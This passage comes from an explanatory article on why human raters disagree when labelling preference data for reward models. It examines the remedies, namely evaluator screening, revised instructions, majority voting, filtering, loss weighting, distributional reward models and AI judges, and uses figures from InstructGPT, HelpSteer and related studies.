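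The team took topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts and had three language models write a reply to each prompt. Three randomly assigned participants marked each reply as acceptable or unacceptable and explained why. They could accept any number of the three replies, including none. After the team removed incoherent prompts and incomplete sets of ratings, 107 prompts remained.

For 85 of these prompts (79%), at least two replies were acceptable to at least two of the three participants. Individual participants accepted more than one reply 70% of the time. A method that keeps only the most widely accepted reply would discard the others, and for 44 prompts, two or more replies tied for first. Chua and colleagues call the discarded replies with majority support "hidden consensus".

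The 79% is much less striking given that people accepted 65% of replies (625 of 963). If each participant had accepted each reply at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more replies with majority support. When the team required all three participants to accept a reply, 21.5% of prompts had several acceptable replies, compared with about 18% expected from random acceptance.

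The team relied partly on the written explanations to separate valid alternatives from error. For a prompt about solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a reply with pragmatic advice. Two also accepted a reply that weighed moral principles against career obligations, because it offered realistic options. Their reason is coherent, which suggests that they read the reply before marking it "acceptable". But the published examples are illustrations and don't show how often the explanations were this good.

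The team also checked whether people who accepted more replies did so indiscriminately. It measured how often each person's accepted replies had majority support, and found almost no correlation with how many replies the person accepted (−0.09). This check can't detect indiscriminate acceptance, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority and only one of the other two participants has to agree. If those two accepted replies at random, at least one of them would agree about 88% of the time, however many replies the person accepted. Random clicking would therefore also produce a correlation near zero.

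All three participants might also accept both replies and still prefer the pragmatic one, so accepting both doesn't mean they disagree about them. The study supports the narrower point that a ranking can make an acceptable reply look bad.

### Does an evaluator's background matter?

If disagreement about safety came from different values, people with different backgrounds might give consistently different ratings. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) tests this with a regression that uses people's ethnicity, age, gender and cultural region of birth, along with the type of conversation, to predict how harmful they find conversations with language models.

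Only two of the 18 main coefficients for raters' background were clearly different from zero. Indigenous raters gave scores 11.4 points lower than the reference group, and raters born in Protestant Europe gave scores 5.9 points higher than raters from the reference region. At the usual 95% level, chance alone would produce about one such result in 18. The type of conversation had a much clearer effect. Ratings were 6.1 points higher for conversations on controversial subjects, with an uncertainty of less than a point either way.

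This doesn't rule out large differences between groups. The plausible range for people born in the African-Islamic region is wide, from 21 points below the reference region to 25 points above it, probably because the study had few raters from there.

Differences are easier to detect when more people judge the same items. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) did this with AI-generated images. The probability that a woman gave an image a higher score than a man did for harm to themselves was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The largest gap was between Black and White raters, at 0.57. For harm to others, the same comparisons gave 0.52 and 0.53. These differences are statistically reliable but too small to predict much about any individual's choice.

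Averages over many items can hide strong disagreement about a few. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), some groups of raters gave an image of "a person with schizophrenia" a score of 1 (mostly not harmful), while others gave it 4 (completely harmful). But each group was a combination of ethnicity, age and gender, and another image in the study had only 25 raters in total, so a group's score for one image may come from a single person.

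Background seems to matter more for some political questions. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which young Malaysians were almost evenly divided over privileges for Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and indigenous peoples. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians favoured equal treatment. If a developer merged answers to that question, the result would depend mostly on how many people they recruited from each group. But about a quarter of Malay respondents did not support the privileges, so a few people from each group can't represent everyone in it.

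### Do reward models work for people they didn't learn from?

Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the group left out, compared with 72.4% of those made by the groups they were trained on.

The drop of less than three percentage points shows that the reward models had learned more than the habits of particular contractors. Other contractors, who hadn't supplied training data or taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors. This is good evidence that new people doing the same job will have similar preferences on ordinary requests.

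The results from the five groups are weak evidence about people in general. Ouyang and colleagues had only about 40 contractors and selected them partly for agreement with the researchers, with a rough minimum of 75% on rankings and on identifying sensitive text. People who saw things very differently were therefore less likely to be hired and to appear in any of the groups. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, about half were Southeast Asian and three quarters were under 35. The researchers don't mention grouping contractors by background. If they divided them at random, each group probably had a similar mix of views.

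The overall accuracy could also hide strong disagreement on a minority of prompts. About 7% of the reward model's training prompts contained sensitive content. Suppose a new group made the same choices as the original contractors except on sensitive prompts, where it always made the opposite choice. If the model had been equally accurate on all types of prompt, its accuracy for this group would fall from 72.4% to about 69.3%, almost the same drop as in the actual test. Nothing suggests that the contractors in the test disagreed in this way, but an average over all prompts couldn't have ruled it out. A separate result for sensitive prompts would have been more informative.

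### Noise to remove or information to keep?

One view is that disagreement is noise around a shared preference. If so, merging votes makes sense because one person's mistake can cancel out another's. Merging also doesn't necessarily make the reward model less accurate. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' test, Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels predicted individual evaluators' choices slightly better than models trained on all labels (66.3% against 64.8% for MultiPref and 68.3% against 67.8% for HelpSteer2). A policy also has to give some answer, even when people disagree about which is best.

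The opposing view is that disagreement carries information about what different people want. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that differences in preference judgements express the diversity of human values, and that datasets should keep each annotator's labels. It also acknowledges that distinguishing these differences from errors is still difficult in practice. Nobody can attempt it later, though, unless the individual labels exist. Most of the comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues collected had only one label, to save money, so they don't show whether other evaluators would have disagreed.

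Keeping the labels doesn't guarantee that the trained model will reflect them. If 60% of people prefer a detailed reply, a policy that always picks the higher-scoring reply will give everyone a detailed one. The penalty for drifting from the original model may reduce this effect, but it wasn't designed to serve the other 40%.

Ghafouri and colleagues take a third position, which is that developers should check whether annotators have stable preferences before adapting reward models to them.

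The best way to handle disagreement seems to depend on its cause. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates some of these causes, listing labeling mistakes apart from requests with several valid replies. Averaging is reasonable for mistakes, but when a request is ambiguous, a majority vote can't reveal what the user meant, though asking the user might. When evaluators prefer different lengths, following the majority usually does little harm, because a user can ask for a shorter reply.

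The case for averaging is weakest when values differ and the result affects some people more than others. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to evaluators from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group. A developer would need enough evaluators from the group and would need to know which evaluators belong to it. For legal reasons, the InstructGPT team couldn't hire contractors by demographic criteria, so it asked applicants which cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech for.

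## Which remedies for inconsistent rankings work?

Remedies for inconsistent rankings aim to produce a more accurate reward model and, in the end, a policy that users prefer. A developer can easily raise the agreement rate by hiring people who think alike or deleting every pair on which they differ, but the remaining rankings may be no better. Few studies measure a remedy's effect on the reward model or the policy, so much of the evidence is about agreement alone.

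### Screening evaluators

For OpenAI's summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few early hires before writing instructions for a larger group. New evaluators went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some pairs they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept evaluators who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and dismissed the weakest performers as the project went on.

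On summaries from one model, these evaluators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about the same as the 73% rate at which the researchers agreed with each other, given the uncertainty in both figures. The evaluators had learned to choose much as a researcher would, but how much the screening contributed is unknown because there was no unscreened group for comparison.

The InstructGPT project comes closer to a comparison, because its second group of contractors never took the screening test. They agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened contractors did. The unscreened group may have judged easier completions, so this doesn't show that screening is useless, but a large benefit should have been visible.

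Screening also narrows the range of opinions among evaluators. An applicant who thinks a model should refuse a request that the researchers would allow can fail the test, just like someone who didn't read the completions. A developer could limit this by screening only on questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a summary contains a claim that isn't in the original post.

### Revising the instructions

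Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) built *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test for reward models that judge replies about images. They rewrote the labeling instructions over several pilot rounds and offered experts $250 an hour to label the test. Three experts judged whether each reply was correct and which of two replies was better.

In the pilots, some experts had marked replies down over points that nobody could settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The new instructions were to look for "major errors and omissions". An accurate reply that said only "this is a photo of a person" now counted as inadequate if the user had asked for a detailed description.

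The share of unanimous judgements on correctness rose from 0.61 to 0.75, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 0.63 to 0.75. When three people answer yes or no and aren't unanimous, exactly one of the three pairs still agrees, so the rate at which two experts agreed on correctness rose from 74% to 83%.

That is a large gain for a few paragraphs of text, but the paper describes no controlled test in which experts judged the same replies under the old and new instructions. The experts may also have improved with practice. Part of the gain comes from making the task easier, because people who stop reporting small errors will disagree less about them. Ignoring small errors suits a benchmark of clear mistakes, but it is less suitable for a reward model if the policy already writes good replies that differ only in small errors.

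### Several labels per pair, or more pairs?

Good instructions don't prevent lapses of attention. The obvious remedy is to ask several people about the same pair and take the majority's choice.

In the training data that Stiennon and colleagues collected, two evaluators agreed 72% of the time. Suppose that every evaluator is right with the same probability $q$ and that their mistakes are independent. As with one person's repeated choices, two of them then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, and setting this to 0.72 gives a $q$ of about 0.83. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

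$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) \approx 0.92$$

A fourth person of the same ability agrees with that majority if both are right or both are wrong, which happens about 78% of the time.

| Evaluators per pair | Label is right | Agreement with another evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 72% |
| 3 | 92% | 78% |
| 5 | 96% | 81% |
| Perfect label | 100% | 83% |

Stiennon and colleagues found that, on pairs that enough people had judged, taking the most common choice of three evaluators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the calculated 78%.

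The match is encouraging, but the calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard. If instead 44% of pairs were so clear that everyone got them right, and evaluators guessed at random on the other 56%, two evaluators would still agree 72% of the time. A majority of three would also be right only 72% of the time, so the extra labels would not improve accuracy. The observed 77% suggests that the real data was closer to equal difficulty.

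A more serious assumption is that evaluators make mistakes independently. If all three fall for the same confidently stated error, the majority vote will be wrong. A researcher who makes the same mistake will agree with them, so the agreement rate can't reveal it.

Despite the improvement, the team usually bought one label per pair to get as many labeled pairs as possible. With a budget of 3,000 judgements, a developer can label 3,000 pairs once, and about 2,500 of the labels will be right under the first set of assumptions. Or it can label 1,000 pairs three times and get about 925 right. The second dataset has a lower error rate, but right labels outnumber wrong ones by about 2,000 in the first and 850 in the second. A reward model learns from patterns across many similar pairs, so scattered mistakes partly cancel out, and the larger dataset also covers more requests.

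Repeated labels make more sense for test data, where a wrong label directly lowers the score of a reward model that predicted correctly. They are also the only way to measure disagreement. As a compromise, the team drew 10% to 20% of each evaluator's questions from a shared pool and used the results to give feedback.

Discussion raised agreement more than voting did. When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time. Some presumably saw an error that a colleague pointed out, but others may have gone along without being convinced.

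### Throwing out doubtful comparisons

After collecting comparisons, a developer can remove the ones that look least reliable. Stiennon and colleagues tried this in two ways. Their evaluators had marked each choice on a nine-point confidence scale, and for each evaluator, the team found the level above which choices should match the researchers' 80% of the time. Choices below that level were less useful for training, but removing them still made the reward model less accurate. Removing the evaluators who agreed least with the others didn't help either.

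A label that is right 65% of the time still carries information about which completion is better, and the Bradley–Terry formula allows for evaluators who sometimes choose the lower-scoring completion. Filtering by confidence also removes close pairs, from which the reward model can often learn the most.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the same summaries to build four training sets, each with 2,000 pairs so that filtering couldn't shrink the data. One set had the pairs with the highest agreement, one had those with the lowest, one had a balanced range, and one had pairs chosen at random. In a typical low-agreement pair, 22 people had split evenly between two summaries about planning a road trip, while in a high-agreement pair all 22 had preferred the same summary.

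The reward model trained on the balanced range was the most accurate on other pairs. The one trained on low agreement was clearly the worst, which was nearly inevitable because the label on an 11–11 split is arbitrary. This result doesn't contradict the OpenAI finding. Developers should replace a doubtful pair with a better one if they can, but deleting it without a replacement may do harm.

Gooding and Mansoor also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. A correlation of 1 means that the scores and ratings rank the summaries in the same order.

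| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Chance probably accounts for a good part of the differences between these sets. The researchers acknowledge that the random set had nearly the same mix of agreement levels as the balanced one, yet its correlation with factual consistency was twice as high. If the differences are real, filtering for agreement changes which qualities a reward model learns, and a developer who cares most about facts should prefer unanimous pairs.

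The team also trained small policies with the four reward models. The balanced range again did best, but only by ROUGE, a crude measure of word overlap that human comparisons were meant to replace.

### Combining the remedies

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia combined screening, long instructions, repeated labels and filtering to build HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of 40,476 pairs. The project had more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, and three to five of them judged each pair. Annotators could search the web to check claims but weren't allowed to use language models.

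The team then kept the three closest votes on each pair of responses, as it had for HelpSteer2-Preference. If five people vote −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first response, the three closest votes are −2, −2 and −1, and their average rounds to −2. The dataset records the first response as "better" and leaves out the two votes for the second, even though only four of the ten possible pairs of people chose the same side.

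The reported kappa of 0.89 was therefore calculated only from the votes left after filtering. The team credits its recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering, but this figure can't be used to separate their effects. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the causes of disagreement, kept every vote and found values of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2 on the same measure.

A better test is to measure what a reward model learns from the data. Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama model on different datasets and tested each resulting model on two benchmarks. RM-Bench includes wrong replies that differ from the right one by as little as one word, and JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

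| Training data | Pairs | Kappa | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 0.88 | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, all | 40,476 | 0.89 | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Its English part | 32,413 | 0.89–0.90 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Its multilingual part | 8,063 | 0.86 | 82.4% | 69.4% |

The full dataset barely improved on its much smaller predecessor. The multilingual part had the lowest annotator agreement (kappa) but the best RM-Bench score, so agreement was a poor predictor of usefulness here.

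Length explains much of the difference between the two reward models on RM-Bench. When both replies were short, the English reward model picked the right one 84.6% of the time, but this fell to 59.8% when the wrong reply was longer. The multilingual reward model's accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The guidelines told annotators to use length only to break ties, but the English reward model still favoured longer replies despite the quality control.

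In reinforcement learning, the order reversed. A policy trained with the English reward model rose from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, while one trained with the multilingual reward model reached 69.8. However, a language model scores Arena Hard and may itself favor longer replies.

### Giving strong preferences more weight

Weighting is a less drastic alternative to filtering. Reward models trained with Nvidia's scaled loss, which gives stronger preferences more weight, scored about one point higher on RewardBench than those trained with the regular loss. Wang and colleagues kept the scaled loss for HelpSteer3-Preference but stopped using RewardBench, because the better replies to its mathematics questions put the final answer in a box and the worse ones put it after a heading. A reward model could therefore tell them apart without checking the mathematics. The small gain on this flawed test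 is weak evidence for the scaled loss, though the comparison still has some value because the flaw was the same for both losses.

The strength of a preference also depends on who gives it. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from Scale AI judged the English part and mostly called one response "better", while annotators from Translated judged the multilingual part and more often gave hedged answers. The prompts may have differed in difficulty, but Wang and colleagues also suspect that one of the two companies trains its annotators to give stronger judgements. If so, the scaled loss gives that company's annotators more influence for no good reason.

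### Training on the spread of votes

When a developer has several votes per pair, it doesn't have to reduce them to a winner. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict how the votes would be distributed. Each completion gets an average score $\mu$ and a spread $s$, which is large if people judge the completion very differently. The gap between two completions then follows a bell curve:

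$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B\big)$$

The second term is the variance of the gap. The correlation ρ accounts for how someone who likes A will probably also like B if the two are similar. The team estimated ρ from the share of evaluators who called a tie.

The next step uses the curve to predict votes. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, a gap of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The area under the curve in each range is the predicted share of that vote. The average gap is 0 in both columns of this example.

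| Vote | Small spread (standard deviation 0.4) | Large spread (standard deviation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | under 0.1% | 22.7% |
| A slightly better | 10.6% | 17.5% |
| Tie | 78.9% | 19.7% |
| B slightly better | 10.6% | 17.5% |
| B significantly better | under 0.1% | 22.7% |

A Bradley–Terry model would predict 50% for both columns.

The loss compares the predicted shares $p_k$ with the actual shares $v_k$. In its usual form, this measure, called KL divergence, is

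$$\text{loss} = \sum_k v_k \log \frac{v_k}{p_k}$$

where $k$ runs over the five possible votes and those that nobody cast add nothing. Suppose two people think A is significantly better and two think B is. The loss is 0.8 for the large spread and 8.6 for the small one, so training pushes the reward model towards the large spread.

The method predicted individual preferences about as well as a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref), and it was better at detecting disagreement. Given one contested pair and one uncontested pair, it identified the contested one about 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, whereas the Bradley–Terry models did slightly worse than chance. An older method that also predicted a spread, but ignored ties and the strength of preferences, correctly predicted only about 53% of individual preferences on MultiPref.

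An accuracy of 62% is still modest. The method needs several votes per pair in its training data, but it can then estimate disagreement on new pairs with one vote or none. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing contested pairs from reinforcement learning or treating them separately, but they didn't train a policy to test whether either helps.

### Comparing answers to different questions

If evaluators are inconsistent mainly because the completions are too similar, a developer could have them compare completions that differ more. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, propose comparing completions of different prompts. For example, an evaluator might decide whether an answer about a drain serves its purpose better than a poem about autumn does.

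Suppose the gap in quality between two replies to the same prompt has a standard deviation of 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an evaluator then picks the better reply about 67% of the time. The gap tends to be wider between replies to different prompts, because some prompts get better replies than others. If this doubles the variance of the gap, the evaluator is right about 73% of the time. Sun and colleagues prove that comparing replies to different prompts improves accuracy on average for a broad class of distributions, provided that evaluators make fewer mistakes as the gap grows.

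The experiments used prompts from Anthropic's public data, with six language models and 40,000 comparisons per experiment. When choosing among 500 replies to each new prompt, reward models trained on comparisons across prompts generally picked better replies than those trained on comparisons within a prompt. The benefit was largest when replies to the same prompt were close in quality, and it shrank when the training pairs matched the best of ten replies with the worst. Randomly drawn pairs were nearly as close in quality as pairs from the middle of the ranking, so close pairs are probably common.

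Existing reward models labeled all of this data in place of human evaluators, with random errors added, and the same kind of score then determined whether the result was good. A reward model gives every completion a number, so comparing advice about a drain with a poem is no harder for it than comparing two poems. A person has to understand both requests and may have no idea how to weigh one completion against the other. The simulation leaves out this difficulty because its error rate depends only on the gap in quality.

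Another reason for caution is that part of the larger gap comes from the prompts themselves, while a policy has to choose among replies to one prompt. Evaluators who prefer poems to answers about plumbing would add consistent comparisons that don't help with that choice. The proposal needs a trial with human evaluators, and a few hundred pairs would be cheap to test.

Sun and colleagues also simulated a simpler remedy that needs no new labels. They trained a classifier to predict whether each reply had won or lost its comparison, without looking at the other reply. The classifier performed better than a Bradley–Terry model when many labels were wrong, but worse when fewer than 10% were. Agreement rates near 72% suggest that more than 10% of human labels are wrong, so the classifier may be worth trying on human data.

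### Can AI judges help?

Nvidia bans its annotators from using language models, which protects the value of its repeated labels. If three annotators ask the same model which response is better and follow its advice, their votes reflect only one judgement, so the majority is no more reliable than the model.

A developer could also replace the annotators with an AI judge. At a temperature of 0, the judge should give the same verdict whenever it gets the same input, unlike people. It can also supply far more verdicts than any group of people could. Wang and colleagues trained judges that write a critique before scoring a response. Averaging 32 scores per response raised their best result from 84.2% to 85.5% on RM-Bench and from 75.1% to 78.6% on JudgeBench. Even one critique takes more than 100 times as much computation as an ordinary reward model's score, so the method suits small evaluations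 better than reinforcement learning.

Averaging verdicts removes random variation but not a bias that affects all of them. The critique-writing judge trained on the English data was right 90.5% of the time when length and formatting favoured the better response, but 72.1% when they favoured the worse one. The ordinary reward model trained on those annotators' choices had learned much the same weakness. In other tests, AI judges changed many verdicts when the two responses swapped places or the losing one sounded more confident, so repeating a verdict on identical input is a weak form of consistency.

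Some judges also reproduce social stereotypes. In the benchmark that Yasunaga and colleagues built, one task shows an image of a person and asks, for example, whether they are rich or poor. The right answer is that this is unclear. A small Llama model preferred that answer in only 21% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred it in 94.5%. The smaller model probably learned the stereotype from human writing, but stronger models can evidently avoid it.

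AI judges are least suitable as substitutes for human evaluators when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues took pairs of refusals on which human evaluators had disagreed and recorded which kind of refusal an AI judge preferred, or a tie if it preferred neither.

| Feature of the refusal | Judge preferred the refusal with it | Judge preferred the refusal without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages professional help | 77% | 12% |
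| Prescribes a solution | 74% | 22% |
| Criticizes the user or the request | 65% | 25% |
| Plainly states that the model can't comply | 22% | 71% |

Where people were split, the judge had a fairly regular preference. That preference contradicts the rules OpenAI once gave its annotators, under which a short, plain refusal got full marks and a judgemental one lost points, so a policy that followed those rules perfectly would do badly with this judge. When requests were ambiguous, a judge also gave replies that covered several interpretations an average of 8.5 out of 10 and replies that asked what the user meant 6.9, although either can be reasonable.

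Models seem better used to assist human evaluators. Zhang and colleagues searched WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, for prompts likely to divide people, using a reward model that predicts the spread of votes. They read the 50 prompts it ranked highest. For 21 of these, some models had complied and others had refused, and eight more were ambiguous. WildBench's AI judge had favoured compliance in all 21. A developer could use the same method to decide which pairs need more human votes.

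Gooding and Mansoor suggest a related approach, in which software labels the easy comparisons and people concentrate on the close ones. They didn't test it, and it works only if the pairs the software classes as easy really are easy. In Yasunaga and colleagues' benchmark, the best models of late 2024 picked the correct one of two replies to general requests about images only about 63% of the time. Newer models presumably do better, but before relying on them a developer should check them against pairs that several people have judged independently, including some on which those people disagreed.
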